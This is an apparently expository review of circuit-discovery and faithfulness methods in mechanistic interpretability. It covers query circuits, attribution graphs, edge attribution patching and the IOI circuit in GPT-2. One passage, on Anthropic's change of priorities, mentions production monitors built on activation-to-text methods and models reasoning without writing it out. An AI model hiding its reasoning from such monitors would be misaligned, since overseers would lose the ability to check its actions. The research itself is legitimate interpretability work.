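*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) uses the original model instead of a substitute. A query circuit is a small set of connections, or edges, between the model's attention heads and MLP blocks that is enough to reproduce its answer to one prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges in total, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has 386,713.

To find a circuit, they first score every edge by how much the output would change if the edge carried its value from a comparison prompt. Patching the edges one at a time took about five hours for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, so they use gradients to estimate all the scores at once, which takes seconds. They then keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges, give the others their values from the comparison prompt, and run the model.

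The usual faithfulness score measures how much of the gap between the two prompts the circuit recovers. If L is the measure of performance, such as a logit difference, then

faithfulness = ( L(circuit) − L(comparison) ) / ( L(model) − L(comparison) )

This works well on IOI, where the gap is large and nearly always has the same sign. On a single exam question, the gap can be close to zero or negative. Wu and Barez give three examples from the marketing section of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Here L is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones, and the last two columns come from unrounded values:

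| Circuit | L(model) | L(comparison) | L(circuit) | Usual score | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, 5,000 edges | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Question 2, 250,000 edges | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Question 3, 5,000 edges | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 2, the model did better when the question was missing, so a circuit that did worse than the model gets a score above 1. The usual score fluctuated widely as circuits grew, even when averaged over all 152 astronomy questions.

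Their replacement, Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), measures how far the circuit's performance is from the model's, in either direction:

NDF = 1 − min( | L(model) − L(circuit) | / | L(model) − L(comparison) |, 1 )

NDF gives a circuit a score of 1 if it matches the model and 0 if it misses by the whole gap or more. It penalizes overshooting as much as falling short, which is right if the aim is to explain what the model did, mistakes included. The score stays between 0 and 1, but it still depends on the comparison prompt because the gap is in the denominator. The circuit for question 1 missed by 0.14 and scored 0, while the same miss on question 3 would have scored about 0.67.

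### Choosing the best of ten circuits

Scoring edges on one prompt gives poor circuits. With 1,000 edges, circuits for single IOI prompts recovered less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on average, while one circuit built from scores averaged over the dataset recovered about 65%. Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and scoring each edge separately, which ignores how edges work together.

The researchers noticed that edges scored on a paraphrase sometimes made a better circuit for the original prompt than edges scored on the prompt itself. Their method, best-of-N sampling, therefore scores the edges on the prompt and on up to nine paraphrases, and builds one circuit from each set of scores. It then runs every circuit on the original prompt and keeps the one with the highest NDF. They use "paraphrase" loosely. GPT-4o reworded the exam questions, but for arithmetic the researchers reordered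 the numbers, and for IOI they used other sentences from the dataset, with different names.

The tests covered 1,000 indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, 500 additions and 500 multiplications of two to five numbers, nine MMLU subjects, and the 1,172 science questions of the ARC Challenge test. On every task, the method found more faithful circuits of a given size than scoring the prompt alone or averaging the scores over the paraphrases. On MMLU, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model, reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Scoring the prompt alone needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same NDF. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 edges (0.3% of the model) reached about 0.4.

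Picking the highest of ten scores inflates any method's result, but selection alone can't explain this one. The best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 on astronomy questions until it had more than 50,000 edges. Wu and Barez also removed each circuit and ran the rest of the model, which scored close to the random level. They take this as evidence that the circuits are necessary. But the rest of the model scored just as badly when the removed circuit was a poor one, so the test doesn't distinguish good circuits from bad ones.

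Stronger support comes from a test on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The doctor said that", where the model strongly favours "he" or "she" according to a stereotype. For 32 prompts, the researchers used SAEs to find gender-related features in the best and worst of the ten circuits, then set those features to zero. This reduced the bias by 0.81 logits with features from the best circuits and by 0.23 with features from the worst. Circuits with a higher NDF therefore yielded more useful features, but zeroing even the best circuits' features reduced the average probability gap of 0.54 by only 0.06.

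Query circuits and attribution graphs have opposite weaknesses. A query circuit consists of the original model's own connections, but NDF measures only the final answer, and hundreds of unlabelled edges don't describe the steps that led to it. The method also works only for single-token answers. Other circuits would work too. When circuits were found for one IOI prompt and its paraphrases, any two shared, on average, only about 30% of their combined edges.

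### Rewording the prompt

None of these tests shows that the model would treat a reworded prompt the same way. In best-of-N sampling, the paraphrases only supply candidate edges, and the score is always computed on the original prompt. A reworded prompt has a new attribution graph, which needs its own interventions to test it.

Researchers can trace the reworded prompt and compare the two traces. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for models that rate text. In one case, the circuits found before and after rewording the instruction shared 75% of their edges, slightly more than circuits found from two halves of the same data. But those circuits are averages over many prompts, so they can match even when the circuits for an individual prompt and its rewording differ. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for locating facts in attribution graphs,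 combines several phrasings of one fact and discards any feature that moves in opposite directions in different phrasings. This removes noise if the model handles all the phrasings alike, but otherwise it discards the features that would have revealed the difference.

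## From one prompt to many

An attribution graph for "36+59=" includes only features that were active on that prompt, and its edge weights hold for that prompt alone. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published a joint assessment of circuit tracing. It describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" and distinguishes them from general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57+39, but it doesn't directly show how the model computes x+y for arbitrary x and y. Similarly, a graph that leads from Dallas to Austin doesn't show how the model stores facts in general.

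In programming, a trace lists the steps a computer carried out in one run. Suppose a program adds column by column and carries 1 whenever the last digits sum to 10 or more. Its trace for 36+59 includes a carry and its trace for 31+42 does not, but neither trace contains the rule. To find the rule, a programmer can read the program or compare many traces. Interpretability researchers have tried both with language models, whose weights are the closest thing to a program.

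### Weights that do not depend on the prompt

In a simple network, the weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers is the same for every input. Features in a transformer have no such single number between them. Part of one transcoder feature's influence on a later one passes through attention heads and changes with every prompt. But the part that passes directly through the residual stream at one position has a fixed strength, which Ameisen and colleagues call the virtual weight. For a source feature s and a target feature t, it is

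V(s→t) = ( sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers from s up to the one before t ) · ( t's encoder vector )

The dot product, V, measures how closely the direction that s writes in matches the direction that t reads from. If s writes (2, 1) and t reads with (0.5, −0.2), V is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. On any prompt, the direct contribution of s to t is V times the activation of s.

Virtual weights are misleading on their own because of interference. Millions of features read from and write to the same stream, so nearly every pair overlaps somewhat. Two features that are never active on the same text can have a large virtual weight that never affects what the model does. In the 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the features on the list had no clear connection to games.

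One correction is to take account of how often the two features are active together. If E is an average over many tokens of ordinary text, a(s) and a(t) are the activations, and 1(a(t) > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise, then

expected residual attribution (ERA) = E[ 1(a(t) > 0) × a(s) ] × V(s→t)

target-weighted ERA (TWERA) = ( E[ a(t) × a(s) ] / E[ a(t) ] ) × V(s→t)

ERA is the average direct contribution of s, counting only tokens on which t is active. TWERA gives more weight to tokens on which t is strongly active, since weak activations often have several unrelated meanings.

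Suppose the target is a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Source A is a lookup feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", with a virtual weight of 0.5. Source B responds to recipes and has a virtual weight of 2.0. Here are their activations on 1,000 tokens, with invented numbers:

| Number of tokens | A | B | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 930 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

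B's virtual weight is four times A's, but B is never active when the target is, so its ERA and TWERA are both zero. For A, the average in the ERA formula is 10 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.04, which gives an ERA of 0.02. For TWERA, the average product of the two activations is 0.08 and the target's average activation is 0.03. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.67, and multiplying by 0.5 gives a TWERA of 1.33. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many of the unrelated concepts dropped out.

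The correction also removes inhibition from the scores. If B's virtual weight were −2.0, B would lower the target's pre-activation by 6 wherever B is active. B could then be the reason the target stays off, but its ERA and TWERA would still be zero. The more reliably one feature suppresses another, the less of the connection these scores capture. TWERA also understates partial suppression, because it gives the least weight to the tokens on which the target is weakest. A map built from these scores could therefore miss how features for familiar names turn off Haiku's "can't answer" features.

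The opposite mistake is possible too. Ameisen and colleagues found that many pairs with extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores, so the score depends heavily on which features are active together. Both scores also leave out everything that attention heads carry. Because both are averages over a collection of text, a different collection could give a different map of how features interact, even though the model's weights are the same.

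### Every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99

Another way to reduce interference is to study only the features active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept the features active on at least ten prompts. They labeled the features in the 36+59 graph using plots of each feature's activity on a grid, with a on one axis and b on the other. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because a+b is constant along a diagonal. A lookup feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" appears as regularly spaced points.

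Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. They followed the same stages as the graph for 36+59, with features of each number feeding lookup features, which in turn fed features of the sum. For example, features that promote answers ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" features, "7 + 8" features and others. The graph for 36+59 could show only the "6 + 9" features, because the others were inactive on that prompt. In the wider study, rough features of the sum also fed more precise ones, and almost no feature represented the full answer until the last few layers.

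This is a class-level explanation, but some parts have stronger evidence than others. The activity plots cover all 10,000 sums. The virtual weights belong to the replacement model and don't show how attention heads bring the two numbers to the "=" sign. The interventions that tested the addition circuit in Haiku itself used only 36+59. For the other 9,999 sums, the map shows which features were active and how they could interact, but the claim that Haiku relies on those interactions is an extrapolation. All the sums also use the same prompt format, so the map may not apply to word problems.

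### Heuristics, lookup tables and clocks

Two other research groups had explained addition in language models differently. Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons and proposed that models use a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron applies a rough rule, such as raising the scores of answers in a certain range, and the right answer gets the most support overall. This fits easily with the account of Ameisen and colleagues, who found features that work like this in Haiku. Their study also shows how rules about the input feed rules about the output, and they call the result a "Graph of Heuristics".

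The account by Kantamneni and Tegmark is harder to reconcile with a lookup table. As Ameisen and colleagues summarise it, a model's representations of numbers contain one component that tracks size and others that repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The component with period 10 is like a clock face with ten marks, on which 36 is at mark 6 and 59 is at mark 9. Combining a straight line for size with a circle gives a helix. To find the last digit of 36 + 59, the model would add the angles. Six tenths of a turn plus nine tenths is one and a half turns, which ends at mark 5. The proposed "Clock" algorithm does this separately for each period and combines the results. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only these components, the model retained much of its accuracy.

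In both accounts, the model works out the rough size and the last digit separately and combines them late. The accounts differ on whether it gets the last digit by rotation, a single operation that works for every pair of digits, or from a lookup table with a separate entry for each pair.

The table could be a coarse description of the rotation. If ten features each respond to one mark on the clock face, a table of their combinations gives the same last digits as adding the angles. A transcoder can use only a few features at a time, so it might produce a table even if the model rotates. The joint assessment makes the related criticism that training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not geometry, so it can "shatter" a continuous shape into separate features. Some evidence on the other side is that Haiku has features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95,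 which cannot be described as combinations of cycles. Ameisen and colleagues take this to be consistent with the error that remains when only the cycles are kept. They regard their account and the Clock account as complementary.

That seems right for the overall plan, but the two descriptions of the last digit suggest different experiments. Last digits of 6 and 9, in either order, occur in 200 of the 10,000 sums. If the model depends on a separate "6 + 9" entry, disabling it should mainly damage those 200. Disabling the plane that contains the period-10 clock should damage nearly all the sums. Both results could occur in one model if numbers arrive in circular form and the MLP blocks combine them entry by entry. A more telling experiment would move a number's representation halfway between two marks. If the model adds by rotation, the sum should also move by half a mark, whereas there is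 no particular reason to expect such an even response from a table. Someone would need to run these experiments on the same model to settle the question.

### Checking one prompt's features on others

At about two hours per attribution graph, analysing all 10,000 sums would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. A faster approach is to find features by tracing one prompt and then measure them on related prompts.

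*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies a task in which GPT-2 small has to name a later year. It starts from an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The researchers took the features with the most influence on the most likely answers and measured which years each feature promoted on about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years.

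Some features were much narrower than they had seemed. One had an effect only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. Another promoted years after about 1712 whatever the starting year, so it supported 1762 even when the war began in 1790. On the original prompt, either feature could be mistaken for one that promotes any year later than the start. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied the same task by averaging over many prompts, and found neurons whose cutoff moved with the starting year. Choosing features from one prompt probably explains part of the difference, since it favours features that suit that prompt's starting year. Goodfire notes that one would expect cutoffs near 12 and 15 from a prompt about 1711.

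*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) turns this kind of check into a procedure. The procedure begins with an attribution graph for one prompt in Gemma-2-2B and keeps the most influential features. A language model suggests concepts that may matter, and the system writes probe prompts that keep the sentence structure but change the content. It then records where and how strongly each feature is active on each probe.

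Fixed rules sort the features by these records. A feature that is most active on the same content word in at least 80% of cases goes into a "semantic" group. One that is most active on function words such as "is", and sits in layer 7 or later, may be a "Say-X" feature, which promotes a particular answer. For "relationship" features, the rule looks at how evenly activity spreads over the prompt:

sparsity = (peak activation − mean activation) / peak activation

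A feature with a peak of 10 and a mean of 6 scores 0.4, which is below the cutoff of 0.45, so it counts as spread out. A feature stays ungrouped unless it fits its group's rules on at least 60% of the probes.

Birardi compared the groups with those from a standard method that clusters features by geometric similarity. Features in the new groups had much more similar activity across prompts (0.76 against 0.13) and peaked more consistently on the same token (0.43 against 0.18). These results are weaker support than they seem, because the rules use some of the same measurements to form the groups.

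The entity-swap tests are more informative about generalisation. For example, one changes the prompt about Dallas, whose answer is Austin, to one about Oakland, whose answer is Sacramento. Birardi reports a transfer rate of 64% for early features, which were at layer 6.3 on average. Say-X features were at layer 16.4 on average and were specialised for particular answers. Birardi concludes that the model has a reusable backbone with specialised parts near the output. Some of that pattern follows from the design, since a feature that promotes "Austin" is not useful when the answer is "Sacramento". The tests also record only whether features are active, and a feature can be active on both prompts while affecting the answer to only one. The interventions that Birardi and Paulo carried out on swapped entities do test effects on the answer, with the mixed results described earlier.

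The choice of probes also limits the conclusions. When Birardi used English probes to study a French prompt about the opposite of "petit", the system found no valid groups. Adding French probes helped, but Birardi still considers the method unreliable across languages.

### Twelve prompts completed with "during"

The joint assessment suggests that future work could automate the search for algorithms by merging the graphs of many prompts. Merging requires a way to decide which nodes in different graphs are the same. Ameisen and colleagues found a simple case in which the obvious rule, matching a feature with itself, fails.

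Researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". If the model had a general "say 'during'" feature, it would be active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them.

None of the simple ways to merge such graphs works well. Keeping only the features that all twelve share leaves nothing that promotes "during". Keeping every feature gives a list that may grow with each new prompt. Averaging makes each feature look unimportant. If twelve features each raise the answer's score by 3 on one prompt and are inactive on the other eleven, each has an average effect of 0.25. ERA has the same weakness, since it is close to an average of many attribution graphs without the edges that pass through attention heads.

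The features for saying "during" were more specific in larger transcoders, which suggests that at least some of the division comes from the transcoder. Researchers call this feature splitting. The result therefore doesn't show that Haiku has many separate mechanisms for saying the word. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond to cases covered by a more specific one. For example, a general feature may respond to all US cities except New York and Los Angeles. A graph for a prompt about New York would then wrongly suggest that the model wasn't using the idea of a US city.

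A smaller transcoder has broader features but captures less of what the model does. Several research groups have proposed nested dictionaries, called Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which might hold both broad and narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues instead group similar features by hand. This makes a single graph readable, but it is hard to tell whether a mechanism generalizes when a different subset of the group is active on each prompt. The claim that the mechanism is the same then depends partly on how the researcher grouped the features.

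Addition avoids much of this difficulty because researchers can list every input and see exactly where each feature is active. They can't list every sentence that continues with "during", or every request that a model should refuse. Ameisen and colleagues did use global weights to find that Haiku's features for harmful requests receive input from features for specific kinds of harm. But they found most global connections hard to understand. They describe the field's ultimate goal as circuits whose parts and connections are valid for all inputs, and acknowledge that their attribution graphs are valid only locally.

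### Anthropic's change of priorities

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of this work, had made that goal less central. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team had long aimed to understand fully how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and over the previous year the team moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

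Besides difficulty, Lindsey cites a growing need to investigate cases in which models behaved badly, and a concern that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more tractable than a full description of its mechanisms. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on these methods, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The change therefore reflects a judgement about which research will produce useful results soonest, and it leaves open whether more complete explanations are possible.

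Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable without a transcoder. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and extends it to language models. If it holds there, researchers could avoid the feature splitting that transcoders cause. They would still have to show that the same neurons serve the same function across a set of prompts, because a clear description of each neuron doesn't establish this.

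The new priorities also involve explanations of different scopes. An investigation of one harmful action mainly needs a single-output explanation, such as what led the model to take it. A monitor has to work on inputs that nobody has examined, so its developers need evidence from many held-out inputs that it reliably detects the intended mechanism, even if they cannot describe that mechanism.

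## Circuits for a task and the tests they must pass

A researcher who starts from an attribution graph has an explanation of one prompt and must widen it afterwards. Most work on class-level explanations starts from a dataset instead and looks for one circuit that accounts for the model's behaviour on all of it. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose a dataset of inputs that represents the task, and a measure of success such as the logit difference.
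2. Pair each input with a counterfactual, a similar input that calls for a different answer.
3. On each pair, score every edge between the model's components by how much the output would change if that edge carried its value from the counterfactual.
4. Average each edge's scores over the dataset and keep the top edges.
5. Take inputs that played no part in the scoring, give all the other edges their counterfactual values, and check whether the model still behaves as before.

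*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses subject-verb agreement as an example. The input "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by a plural verb such as "are", and its counterfactual, "The key on the cabinet", by a singular verb such as "is". The paper measures success as the probability the model gives to verbs that agree with the subject, minus the probability it gives to verbs that don't.

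### Scoring every edge at once

Patching edges one by one is slow, so researchers usually estimate the scores from gradients, as Wu and Barez did for query circuits. The basic method is edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge carries the output of one component, u, into the input of a later one, v. If z(u) is u's output on the original input and z′(u) is its output on the counterfactual, then

EAP score of u→v = ( z′(u) − z(u) ) · g(v)

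Here g(v) is the gradient at v's input, which measures how steeply the loss rises as that input changes. The loss is the measure of success with its sign reversed, so a positive score means patching the edge would make the model do worse. Scoring all the edges takes one forward run on the counterfactual and one forward and backward run on the original.

The estimate assumes that the slope at the original input stays the same all the way to the counterfactual, and often it doesn't. Suppose an edge carries a value z, and the loss is −z up to z = 2 and stays at −2 beyond that. If z is 4 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual, patching the edge would raise the loss from −2 to 0. But the slope at z = 4 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

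Hanna and colleagues correct this with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

EAP-IG score of u→v = ( z′(u) − z(u) ) · ( average of g(v) over m blends )

If the edge's value changes in proportion to the blend, five evenly spaced blends give values of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The slopes at these values are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, which average −0.4. The score is (0 − 4) × (−0.4) = 1.6, fairly close to the true value of 2. Hanna and colleagues also use five blends in practice.

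The researchers tested the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, plain EAP's circuits were useless with fewer than 1,000 edges. Many of the edges it chose came from heads that received no input from the rest of the circuit, and removing these edges left nothing of the 100- and 200-edge circuits. EAP-IG avoided this problem, partly because it gave a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which most of the model needs to work. But on indirect object identification (IOI), both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits found by actual patching exceeded 80%.

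### What the average hides

Averaging the scores assumes that the model handles every example in the same way. Here are invented scores for four edges on two examples:

| Edge | Example 1 | Example 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 2 | −2 | 0 |

A researcher who keeps two edges gets A and C. This circuit is right for example 1 but omits the edge that matters most on example 2. Keeping three edges gives A, B and C, but neither example uses all three. D matters on both examples, but its effects cancel out in the average because patching it hurts performance on one and helps on the other.

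*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that the standard procedure never checks whether the examples share a mechanism, and can return only one circuit even if they don't. Even when the examples do share a mechanism, the circuit can be unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that scores in GPT-2 small vary from input to input even when researchers patch every edge exactly. Averaging over a limited sample and then applying a threshold turns these small fluctuations into visibly different circuits.

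### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit that later studies test most often predates these automatic methods. Wang and colleagues found it largely by hand in 2022. They worked backwards from the logits, looking first for attention heads that affected the logits directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's influence on chosen later parts of the model and leaves its other effects alone.

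The result was a set of 26 attention heads in seven groups. They carry out a simple algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the groups work as follows:

| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
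| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | Read the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Read "went" and give a similar signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | "to" | Read the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | "to" | Read "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | "to" | Lower the logits of the names they read |
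| Backup name movers | "to" | Take over if the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues tested the roles separately. To check that the three name movers copy any name, they calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the signal about repetition is mostly a position. Altering where the repeated name first occurred had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing which name was repeated, but not its position, had less than 8%.

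To the researchers' surprise, performance fell by only 5% when they removed all the name movers at once, because eight backup heads compensated. They suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. The purpose of the two negative name movers is also uncertain, but they may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

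The explanation covers only attention. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks intact in all their experiments, but the model can't do the task if every MLP block after the first is removed.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging the circuit as a whole. Let F be the mean logit difference over the dataset, M the full model and C the circuit. They run C by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that contain three unrelated names.

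Faithfulness requires the circuit's score, F(C), to be close to the model's score, F(M). The model's mean logit difference is 3.56 and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness requires the circuit to include everything the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either one alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that includes only one is incomplete. Removing that one reveals the gap, since the model carries on while the explanation has nothing left. In general, for every set K of heads in the circuit, the difference

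| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

should be small. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so the researchers could only sample them. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. But when they built up K one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal performance. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody had an explanation for them.

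Minimality requires that removing any head changes the circuit's performance, at least after some other heads are removed. Every head passed, but removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

A circuit can be faithful without being complete. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and some of the redundant heads in other groups. Its performance differed from the model's by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. It did clearly worse on completeness tests using random sets and whole groups of heads, though the targeted search found equally serious failures in both circuits.

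They also used the explanation to predict a mistake. If the model discards repeated names, repeating the right name should make it choose the wrong one more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a similar sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the algorithm because the test used sentences outside the original dataset, though the researchers admit that someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit. When "Mary" was repeated, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the original account doesn't cover.

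### Scores above 100% and below zero

Later work usually measures faithfulness with the ratio already given for query circuits, which is the share of the gap between the counterfactual and the full model that the circuit recovers. For IOI, a counterfactual with three unrelated names has a logit difference of roughly zero, so the ratio is close to F(C) / F(M). For Wang and colleagues' circuit, this is 3.10 / 3.56 = 87%.

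The ratio can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. If its logit difference were 4.5, it would score 126%. A circuit that prefers "John", with a logit difference of −0.5, would score −14%. A score above 100% means that the circuit omits something that lowers the full model's logit difference, so the circuit fails to explain the model even though it does the task better.

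*MIB* handles this by giving two scores, each calculated over circuits of many sizes. The area under the faithfulness curve rewards circuits for containing parts that help with the task, so it suits researchers who want to find those parts. The area between the curve and 1 penalises circuits for doing either better or worse than the model, so it suits researchers who want to reproduce what the model does.

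The score also depends on details of the test that have little to do with the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they ablate a model, including whether to replace whole components or single edges, and with what values. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same choices. For the IOI circuit:

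- Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores.
- Replacing activity with its value on another sentence gave lower scores than replacing it with an average.
- Ablating at every word, and not only where the circuit doesn't claim a role for the head, also lowered the scores.

Ablating edges at specific words best matches what Wang and colleagues claim about the circuit, and that version gave a median well above 100%.

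The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit by calculating the percentages first. The scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. So although the circuit's average logit difference is 87% of the model's, the two don't match on many individual sentences.

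Some of this disagreement is about what the task is. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose workings are known because other researchers compiled it from a program. It reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the edge's value with one from another input changes nothing, and the edge isn't counted as part of the circuit. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, which the model needs, so under that ablation the edge is essential. Three automatic methods had seemed to make errors on this model because they used values from other inputs, while the "correct" circuit assumed zeros. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Similarly, zeroing values in the IOI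 task gives a circuit that includes the parts that make the model output a name at all, while replacing values with averages leaves only the parts that determine which name.

### Formal tests and worst cases

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should beat the full model about as often as it loses to it.
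- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained models, the IOI circuit and one for choosing a later year (the "greater-than" task) failed all three. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed two, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one, both in very small models.

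The equivalence test is strict, because a circuit that does slightly worse than the model on nearly every sentence fails it. The minimality result is harder to dismiss, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. Still, neither circuit was an arbitrary selection, since both were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model.

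An average can also hide rare but large failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran circuits on a million combinations of an input and a counterfactual. They measured how far each circuit's predictions were from the model's using KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens and is zero if the predictions are identical. For IOI, the mean was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. Many of the sentences with the highest divergence involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. The greater-than circuit did better, with a mean of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer matched the model's.

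This test is harsher than Wang and colleagues' own. The counterfactual could mention a different object and place, so everything outside the circuit carried information about an unrelated sentence, and the KL divergence measures changes in the probability of any word, not just the two names. The results are therefore compatible with 87% faithfulness on the logit difference, but they show that the circuit can't replace the model on every sentence of the task. The dataset contained only eight objects, so there may be other failures that nobody has looked for. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes proofs as an alternative to samples, with algorithms that guarantee a circuit stays faithful throughout a continuous region of inputs.

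### Many circuits that pass the same test

Even a circuit that passed every test might not be the only one to do so. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each part of the network by itself and found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

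They then asked what the neurons in each circuit were doing. Several algorithms compute XOR correctly, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers counted the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activity, and found an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicts. This gave no unique answer either, because both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to map them onto neurons.

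The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it rules out few candidates, but a language task can also be performed by many different circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for alternative IOI circuits. They trained a selection of edges to perform IOI with every other edge set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier results. This gave two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every sentence, and they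 had 96 edges in common, or 4.1% of their combined total. They later found 20 such circuits. They also found one with just three edges, and could find another good circuit after removing any one of the three.

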